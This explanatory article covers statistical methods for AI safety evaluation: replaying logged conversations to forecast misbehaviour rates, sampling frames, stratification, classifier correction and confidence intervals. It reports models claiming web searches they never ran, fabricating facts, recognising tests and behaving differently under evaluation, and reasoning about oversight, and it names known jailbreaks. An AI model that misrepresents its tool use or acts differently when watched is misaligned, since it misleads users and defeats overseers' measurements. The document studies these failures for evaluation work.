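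But some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences largely persist from one model to the next, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. The correlation, calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about 1.5×.

Williams and colleagues had registered formal tests of their forecasts against both rivals. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

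score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. A lower score is better. The test takes the difference between the two methods' scores in each category and counts how many combinations of signs for those differences give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one. Nine categories allow 512 combinations, and 24 meet this condition. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts is therefore 24/512, or 0.0469.

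That figure belongs to the last of three versions of the analysis:

| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after a change to the simulation | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.6567 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.0469 |

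The forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release were not significantly better than either alternative. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, still before looking at the real failure rates. After looking, they found two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. One was a programming error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and the other was a GPT-5.2 rate copied as 74 instead of 267.7. They say the final result against Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory.

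The results also depend heavily on a few categories. Sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing account for three-quarters of the net advantage over Challenging Prompts. In the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates, the simulation's much better forecast for lying about tools is nearly offset by its worse forecast for fabricated facts. The rate of lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, and the simulation forecast 198.2. For fabricated facts, it forecast 127.2 when the real rate was 322.3, and GPT-5.2's rate would have been much closer.

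Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation forecast better than GPT-5.2's rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This comparison sorts the categories by the outcome being forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rates means forecasting no change, which must be wrong by at least 1.5× in the first group and by less in the second, and nobody knows before release which group a category will fall into. The simulation can still warn of a change, which a forecast of no change can't do, and the average score doesn't capture that advantage.

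The simulation may predict whether a rate will rise or fall better than it predicts the rate itself, because predicting the direction only requires comparing the simulated rates for the old and new models. An error that inflates both rates by the same factor doesn't change which is higher.

### Where the errors come from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer forecast.

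To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / real rate)

The first factor is prefix error, which arises because people wrote different things to the old model than to the new one. The second is environment error. Both sides of this comparison use the same model and the same source of conversations, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay.

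Environment error caused most of the worst forecasts. Without it, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×, so it must have made the error on calculator hacking at least eight times as large. The researchers suspect that it arose mainly because the software they used to generate replies differed from the software in the real product, and they say they have since fixed this.

For these releases, random selection from recent logs worked fairly well. The larger problem was that a replayed conversation differs slightly from the original. Prefix error could grow if a new model changed how people use the product. In a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The study drew on long periods of past traffic, and its authors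 now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

### What the comparison with production leaves out

The sample represents only part of OpenAI's traffic. It excludes people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, OpenAI's own staff, Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and the API, which other companies use to build on its models. The check after release has the same gaps, so agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't show whether the forecast holds for a law firm that uses ChatGPT Enterprise or an attacker who works through the API.

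The graders have a similar weakness. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, so if it missed half of all bad replies, both measured rates would be halved and the forecast would still look accurate. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

A grader can also make more mistakes with one model than with another. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor in some categories on production-like traffic, and OpenAI suspected that differing rates of false positives might be the cause. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the model's system card, the blogger thezvi objects that a developer who hasn't had time to investigate such a flaw has to assume the worst.

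Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the study, and a full replication would require the company's logs. The study tested models from only one series, and its researchers worked for OpenAI, which owns both the method and the models.

### Models can tell tests from real use

Hard prompts can also mislead because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

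| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

(Scheming is covertly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking is gaming the scoring rule instead of doing the task.)

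Simulated conversations closely resemble real ones on the first measure, and the other two rates are low for both. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests often came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The 26.8% for scheming tests is less general than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one dataset that makes up more than half of the transcripts. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test in several of the other datasets.

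The classification rates show that tests are easy to recognize, but they don't show that recognition changes what a model does. A later study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI compared behaviour directly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They ran six models on a test of whether coding agents respect warnings and looked at comparable cases from real Codex use. All six did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they know that someone is watching.

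In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The purpose a model inferred for the test seems to have mattered more than whether it recognized the test. Runs in which the model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and there were only six models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for ranking models even though its scores were too low.

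Replaying real conversations is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and runs commands, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of other tool calls and read-only access to network services.

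The judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable model may notice inconsistencies that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI acknowledges that simulated tool responses can reveal that a replay is artificial, and that an environment that fooled one generation of models may not fool the next. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI has reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The low rates for GPT-5.2 can't be assumed to hold for these models. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour from OpenAI staff's Codex traffic.

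### Can outsiders do the same with public conversations?

Researchers without access to private logs could replay WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. People contributed their chats between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The collection therefore over-represents people willing to publish their chats, and it is two to three years older than the traffic it would represent. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

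Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 random WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories, and 95% of its forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate. Replaying WildChat messages did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although that behaviour did not exist when people wrote the messages.

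Another obstacle for outsiders is that developers rarely show them a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6× to 4.0× for misaligned conduct, but roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know whether the model was actually uncertain.

Predictions from WildChat were worst for six categories tied to tool use and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their 3.6× average for a group of eight categories that includes all six, so the two figures probably come from different ways of averaging. Their likelihood-based score also shows a significant gap.

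Public conversations let outsiders compare different companies' models on the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

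This is surprising, given how different the inputs are. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about behaviour in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on everyday faults such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out favouritism because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

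Nobody has compared the forecasts for the other companies' models with what those models do in real use. WildChat began as ChatGPT traffic, so it may represent OpenAI's users better than other companies' users. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that other developers check public datasets against their own private logs, which would show outsiders how far to trust those datasets without releasing private conversations.

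### What a replay cannot show

Williams and colleagues also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a rate of about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000. At that rate, the roughly 700,000 real conversations they checked after release should contain about 20 cases. They assumed that their audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The audit found nothing new, which supports the prediction if that assumption holds. The main evidence for the assumption is that the same kind of audit, run retrospectively on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour.

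If a chatbot writes ten million replies a day, a behaviour just below the 0.003% threshold would still occur almost 300 times a day. The method works for somewhat rarer behaviours if someone is already tracking them, and OpenAI puts the limit for these at about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but they have not yet tried this.

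Larger samples would not help with requests that nobody has made yet. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as operate a new tool, users and attackers will ask for things that don't appear in the old logs. A replay also stops after one reply, so it misses how attackers adapt to the answers they get. Testers still have to write prompts to cover these cases.

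## How is a sampling frame built, and how is a sample drawn from it?

Building a representative test starts with writing down the claim it should support. The claim has to be specific enough to make clear what to count and where to look for it, as in "In September, fewer than 0.5% of conversations with our assistant contained harmful instructions." A claim like "Our assistant is safe" is too vague to guide a sample.

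### Choosing what to count

The unit that the tester draws and counts can be a turn (one user message and the reply), a whole conversation, a user or a task. The choice of unit can change the result even when the data stay the same. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful text, on a million chatbot conversations and found at least one flagged message in 5.4% of them. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) ran the tool on individual messages from a sample of the same collection, and it flagged 3.1% of user messages and 4.1% of replies. A conversation has several messages, and one flagged message is enough for the whole conversation to count as flagged.

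Counting users can even reverse a ranking. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to talk a model out of its safety rules. One called Narotica appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, while Do Anything Now appeared 2,337 times and came from 531. A company that wants to know how many harmful replies to expect should count messages, and by that measure Narotica is the bigger problem. If it wants to know how many people are trying to break its rules, Do Anything Now is two and a half times as common. (The users here are really internet addresses, since nobody had to register.)

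### Setting the period

Whoever makes the claim must also state which products, languages and dates it covers. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), part of a series on how people use the company's Claude models, shows how much the dates can matter. Personal matters made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier reports in the series each used a seven-day sample, but Anthropic now samples some conversations every day.

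Usage also changes over months. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November and 19% in February.

### Four frames and what they leave out

A developer can usually sample from its own logs. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's logs to study which kinds of work people bring to Claude. Outsiders can use public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. For tests of capability, the frame can be a list of tasks people do at work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used such a list to build *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work.

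| Frame | Contents | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude logs in the 2025 study | One million conversations from Free and Pro accounts, December 2024 to January 2025 | Business and API customers; tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts |
| WildChat | About a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, April 2023 to April 2024 | People unwilling to publish their chats, or who never came across the site |
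| LMSYS-Chat-1M | One million conversations with 25 models, April to August 2023 | Most everyday users; conversations in which the makers found personal information |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Manual work; tasks that need private data, proprietary software or contact with other people |

A tester should compare the frame with the population and look for missing items, duplicates, items that don't belong, and items that are out of date.

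Missing items do the most harm when the reason they are missing is related to the outcome. The cut-off of 15 conversations and five accounts in the Claude study protects users' privacy and makes little difference to a study of common tasks, but a safety tester who applied the same rule would delete the rare requests that matter most. WildChat has no GPT-4 traffic from July to October 2023 because its makers ran out of money for that service. They also held back 14,743 conversations for another benchmark, whose makers describe it as a set of challenging tasks. The public release may therefore be slightly easier than the original traffic, though only 1.4% of the conversations were held back.

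LMSYS-Chat-1M has many duplicates. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts that someone had probably submitted by script, and they left them in to reflect what the website received. Keeping the duplicates is right for a claim about the website's traffic. For a claim about the different things people ask, a prompt that appears 1,000 times has 1,000 chances of selection when it should have one. The tester can either keep one copy or give each copy a weight of 1/1,000.

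Whether an item belongs in the frame also depends on the claim. Many people came to the LMSYS website to compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Such conversations belong in a study of how people test chatbots but not in a study of ordinary use. The mix also varies by model. The moderation tool flagged a user message in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the website's default model, and in 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B.

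WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain about a million real conversations, but people used the chatbots for very different things. Requests for creative writing and similar help make up 62% of a sample of English conversations in WildChat, and coding makes up 7%. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions are about coding and software. Zhao and colleagues worry that WildChat may have too many coders because they hosted its chatbot on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, but the 7% share for coding suggests that this is not the dataset's main problem.

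The two collections also differ in how much harmful content they contain. The moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, about twice the share in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure comes from a random sample of 1,000 examples, but its standard error of about half a percentage point is too small to explain the gap. Neither site required registration, so anonymity can't easily explain the gap either, though Zhao and colleagues suggest that it attracts people who want to discuss things they would avoid on a site with accounts.

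### Job tasks as a frame

The usual starting point for tests of professional work is O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor that breaks 923 occupations into 18,796 tasks. Language models can't lay bricks, so testers first filter the list for work done on a computer, and the filter largely decides what the population is:

- *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) kept 10,131 tasks from 512 occupations.
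- Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, counted 5,806 tasks in 743 occupations.
- *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) kept 2,131 tasks from 287 occupations.

The studies had somewhat different aims, which explains part of the spread. Filters also make mistakes. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* used GPT-4o to decide which jobs mainly involve computers, and reports that the model sometimes excluded nurses and teachers, whose work is widely thought to be exposed to AI.

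For GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it considered only occupations in which at least 60% of tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital, and chose those with the highest total pay. It then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote tasks based on their own work and matched them to O*NET's list of tasks. The full benchmark has 30 tasks for each occupation, and a public subset has five.

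This procedure gives GDPval broad coverage. Wang and colleagues compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents and found that none covered a larger share of work domains or skills. But GDPval is not a probability sample of professional work, because the experts chose which tasks to write up. People who are asked for an example of their work may well pick something self-contained and presentable. On the public subset, graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the human expert's or better. Each occupation has five tasks in this subset, so all occupations count equally toward that figure, however many people work in them. An analyst could reweight the occupations by employment or pay, but no weighting would show how typical the tasks are within each occupation.

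*JobBench* (2026) also starts from O*NET, but it selects 35 occupations whose workers most wanted to hand tasks to AI. This rule gives a different population, so a model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other without either score being wrong.

### Drawing the sample and weighting it

In a simple random sample, every combination of items of the chosen size is equally likely to be drawn, so every item in the frame has the same chance of selection. The tester numbers the items and uses a computer to pick numbers at random. The share of failures in the sample then estimates the share in the frame without any weighting.

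A sample drawn from a good frame can still become unrepresentative if researchers then select from it by judgement. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate real prompts from 1 to 10 for how useful they would be in a benchmark. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on 52% of 50 prompts rated above 8 and on 22% of 50 rated below 2. The highly rated prompts separate the two models better, but using only those would overstate how often users notice a difference.

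In a stratified sample, the tester divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. This guarantees that small groups, such as speakers of a rare language, appear in the sample. It also reduces sampling error if outcomes differ between strata, because the tester fixes the number of items drawn from each. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling for benchmarks, and argue that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a larger one.

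The chances of selection can differ between items as long as the tester knows them. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed in 1952 how to correct for the differences:

estimated total = sum of (y / π) over the sampled items

Here y is an item's outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and π is its chance of selection. Each selected item counts for y/π, so a selected harmful conversation that had a one-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20 harmful conversations. On average, an item contributes π × y/π = y to the estimate, which is the amount it adds to the true total.

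Sessions had unequal chances of selection in the survey from Anthropic's June 2026 report. To study how respondents used Claude, Anthropic drew up to 20 random sessions from each. A respondent with 20 sessions had all of them included, while each session of a respondent with 200 had a one-in-ten chance. This is suitable for describing people, but to describe sessions, an analyst would have to count each of the second respondent's sampled sessions ten times. Anthropic also dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions. Weighting cannot correct for their absence because they had no chance of selection.

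Other people can check or repeat the draw only if the tester records how it was done. The record should include the claim, the frame's date and exclusions, the random seed, each item's chance of selection, and any sampled items that nobody could label. Dropping items because they were too hard to label would reintroduce selection bias.

### Estimating a rare harm

Stratification is especially useful when the outcome is rare. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 conversations and a cheap classifier that flags 10,000 of them. Harm occurs in 20% of the flagged conversations and 0.2% of the others, so 2,000 flagged and 1,980 unflagged conversations are harmful, or 3,980 in total. The company doesn't know how many conversations in either group are harmful, and it can afford to have people label 1,000 conversations.

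Labeling only flagged conversations, where people find harm most often, would miss half the harm. It would give an estimate of about 2,000, which would look precise because its standard error would be only about 120.

If the company samples both groups, it multiplies the harmful share in each sample by the size of the group and adds the results. The standard error of the total is:

standard error = √(sum over groups of N² × p(1 − p) / n)

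Here N is the number of conversations in the group, p is the rate of harm in the group, and n is the number labelled. The group size is squared, so an error in the rate for the large unflagged group affects the overall estimate far more than the same error in the small flagged group.

Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper on representative sampling shows that, when all labels cost the same, the best way to divide them among groups is in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), each group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. That product is 4,000 for the flagged group and about 44,230 for the unflagged one, so 8.3% of the labels should go to flagged conversations.

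| How the company uses 1,000 labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 10 | about 990 | 1,990 |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 10 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 1,990 |
| Neyman allocation | 83 | 917 | 1,525 |

Splitting the labels equally is no better than ignoring the classifier, because the unflagged group accounts for 99% of the variance. With 500 labels in that group, the company expects to find one harmful conversation. Each one it finds adds 1,980 to the estimated total, so finding none or two instead of one changes that total by half.

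Neyman allocation makes the estimate as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 1,700 conversations. The estimate is still rough because the company expects to find fewer than two harmful conversations among the 917 unflagged ones. About 16% of the time, it will find none and report a total of around 2,000.

The formula requires the rates of harm that the company is trying to measure, so in practice the company would use last month's rates or estimates from a small pilot. A moderate error in these rates increases the standard error only slightly. For example, the standard error is about 1,590 if the company labels 200 flagged and 800 unflagged conversations. But assuming that unflagged conversations contain no harm would be dangerous, because the formula would then assign them no labels.

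A finer division would help more. Suppose a lower threshold on the same classifier picks out 90,000 borderline conversations that contain 1,780 of the 1,980 missed cases. With three groups and Neyman allocation, the standard error falls to about 950. The classifier can be wrong about many of these conversations and still help, as long as it puts more of the harmful ones in a smaller group.

The best allocation also depends on the claim. If the company wants to know what share of its alarms are genuine, only the flagged conversations matter. Its 83 labels on those conversations give a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, while 500 labels would give 1.8.

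### Correcting a prevalence for a classifier's mistakes

So far, the people who label the conversations have made no mistakes. A company that lets a classifier label everything has no sampling error at all, but the share it flags can be far from the true prevalence. If p is the prevalence, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate, the classifier will flag a share q of:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

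Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, writing about medical screening in 1978, solved this for the prevalence:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a judge model flags 30% of replies, catches 90% of bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, the estimated share of bad replies is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 25%.

The correction is much less useful for rare harms. The classifier in the example above flags 1% of conversations, with a true positive rate of 50.25% and a false positive rate of 0.80%. With the exact rates, the formula gives the correct answer of 3,980. But if the company's measurement of the false positive rate is off by 0.1 percentage points, the estimate changes by about 2,000. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 8,000 harmless conversations. The company could get the same precision without the classifier by labelling 1,000 random conversations.

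The formula also assumes that the classifier has the same two error rates in the population as in the test that measured them. This assumption often fails when the test cases were hand-picked. If the measured true positive rate is too high, the corrected prevalence will be too low.

WildChat shows why raw flag rates need some correction. Zhao and colleagues ran a second classifier, Detoxify, which flagged 8.1% of user messages, while OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% and both flagged only 3.7%. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool must miss many toxic messages. At least one tool flagged 10.5% of messages, but we can't tell how close that is to the true rate without checking a random sample of the messages that neither flagged.

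### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids the need to carry error rates over from another test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a large set of machine labels with a small random sample that people have labelled too:

estimate = machine rate on the large set − (machine rate − human rate on the small sample)

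The part in brackets measures the machine's bias, and the subtraction removes it. For an average, survey statisticians call this the difference estimator.

Suppose a judge model flags 12% of 10,000 replies. People then label another 200 random replies from the same source and find 18 bad ones (9%), while the judge flags 26 of the 200 (13%). The judge's rate is four points too high on the small sample, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 4% = 8%. Its standard error is:

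standard error = √(variance of (machine − human) / n + variance of machine labels / N)

Here n is 200 and N is 10,000. If the judge and the human labelers disagree on 12 of the 200 replies, this comes to 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 from the human labels alone.

The method can do worse than the human labels alone if the machine is poor. In the rare-harm example, four out of five flags are wrong. With 1,000 random human labels, the formula gives a standard error of about 3,150 for the total, compared with 1,990 without the classifier. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ, that sets how much the machine labels count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate for AI evaluations in this form:

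estimate = λ × machine rate on the large set + average of (human − λ × machine) on the small sample

Setting the weight λ to 0 ignores the machine labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the machine labels are biased. In the rare-harm example, the best weight is about 0.2, which reduces the standard error to 1,890. Proportional stratification uses the same information and has the same standard error. Neyman allocation has a lower one because it also changes which conversations people label.

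Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / N))

In this version N includes the human-labelled items, and ρ is the correlation between the machine and human labels. In the example with 200 human labels, ρ² is about 0.5, so adding the judge makes them as informative as almost 400 human labels. Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. The classifier in the rare-harm example has a ρ² of only 0.1. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition.

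The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people, because a judge that slightly favours one system's style can agree with them on most items and still get the comparison wrong. In one of Arawjo's simulations, agreement beyond chance was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but tests on the raw judge scores still found differences that didn't exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

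People must label a random sample, not items chosen because they look interesting or because the judge seems unsure about them. The developer also can't use the labelled sample to improve the judge, because the judge would then make fewer mistakes on it than on other items. The method corrects the machine labels only towards the human ones. Expert graders of GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time, so human labels on tasks like these also contain a good deal of error.

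### When there is no frame

All of these methods need a list to draw from, and for some claims no such list can exist. Old logs lack the requests that a new model's abilities will prompt. Task lists don't supply those requests either because, as Handa and colleagues point out, O*NET can't include jobs that AI has yet to create. Confirmed cases of a model deceiving its developers on its own initiative are also too scarce to sample.

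Attackers also react to the defence, so last month's mix of attacks goes out of date when a developer blocks the most popular jailbreak. Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online, so one popular post might change the mix within days. The defence changes too. The share of toxic replies in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models.

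Testers in this position usually list the categories they care about, such as types of harm, attack techniques and languages, and write items for each. This is purposive coverage, a good way to find out what a test has left out and where to add items. Wang and colleagues sorted benchmark tasks by field and found that management accounts for only 1.4% of the tasks, although 88% of management work is digital. Legal work accounts for 0.3%, although 70% of it is digital.

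Covering a category is much weaker than representing it. Wang and colleagues count a category as covered once a single task falls into it, so one question about contract law would count as covering legal work, even though it wouldn't show how well a model handles legal work.

Results by category can at least put limits on the overall failure rate. If a model fails on 2% of cases in its best category and 12% in its worst, its overall rate must lie between 2% and 12%, whatever the mix of cases. As with separate results for blatant and subtle misuse, this works only if the categories cover every kind of case that will occur and the cases tested in each are typical of that category.

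Neyman's 1934 paper discusses a well-known failure of this approach. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose a sample of their country's census records to keep. They picked 29 of 214 districts so that the averages matched the whole country on seven characteristics. The sample differed badly from the country in other respects. Balancing a test set across types of harm and languages could go wrong in the same way if failures depend on something else, such as conversation length.

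A tester can still use random selection by building an artificial frame. Crossing 30 attack techniques with 40 harmful requests and ten languages gives 12,000 combinations, and a computer can draw 500 of them at random. This prevents the tester from favouring combinations that look promising, and lets them calculate a valid confidence interval for the failure rate across all 12,000. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about how closely those combinations resemble what attackers will try, which is a matter of judgement.

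## How uncertain is a score from a small test set?

A score from a small test set can be far from the true value even when the items are a random sample. The usual way to show this uncertainty is an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This interval works well with thousands of items, but with 50 it is often too narrow and can even have zero width.

### Four intervals for one score

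Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 randomly drawn items right. The standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 82% to 98%. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

That approximation is poor for small samples with scores near 0% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98.3%, the top of the interval, would score 45 or lower only about once in 650 tests. A model with a true accuracy of 81.7%, the bottom of the interval, would score 45 or higher about once in 12. For a 95% interval, both chances should be about one in 40, so the usual interval extends too far up and not far enough down.

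The fault lies in using one standard error, calculated from the observed score, for every possible true value. Edwin Wilson's method from 1927 gives each candidate value θ its own standard error and keeps the candidates within 1.96 of those standard errors from the observed score s:

(s − θ)² ≤ z² × θ(1 − θ) / n, with z = 1.96

Solving this for θ gives the two limits:

limits = [s + z²/(2n) ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

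For 45 of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 79% to 96%.

Clopper and Pearson's exact method, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the true accuracy at which a model would score 45 or higher 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which it would score 45 or lower 2.5% of the time. Over repeated samples, at least 95% of exact intervals contain the true value, whatever that value is, but the intervals are usually wider than necessary.

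A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each accuracy is before the test. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, then after 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 46 and 6, each one more than the matching count. The middle 95% of this distribution is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it.

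| Method | 45 of 50 right | 50 of 50 right | Coverage if the true accuracy is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 81.7% to 98.3% | 100% to 100% | 64% |
| Wilson | 78.6% to 95.7% | 92.9% to 100% | 92% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 78.2% to 96.7% | 92.9% to 100% | 98% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 78.6% to 95.6% | 93.0% to 99.9% | 92% |

The last column gives the share of 50-item tests in which the interval would contain the true value. A model with a true accuracy of 98% gets all 50 items right 36% of the time. The normal interval then shrinks to a single point at 100% and does not contain the true value. Safety tests often produce scores this close to the limit, because most models refuse most harmful requests.

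### When the usual interval fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail to contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated the whole exercise five times.

With 100 test items, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size, while the exact intervals were too wide.

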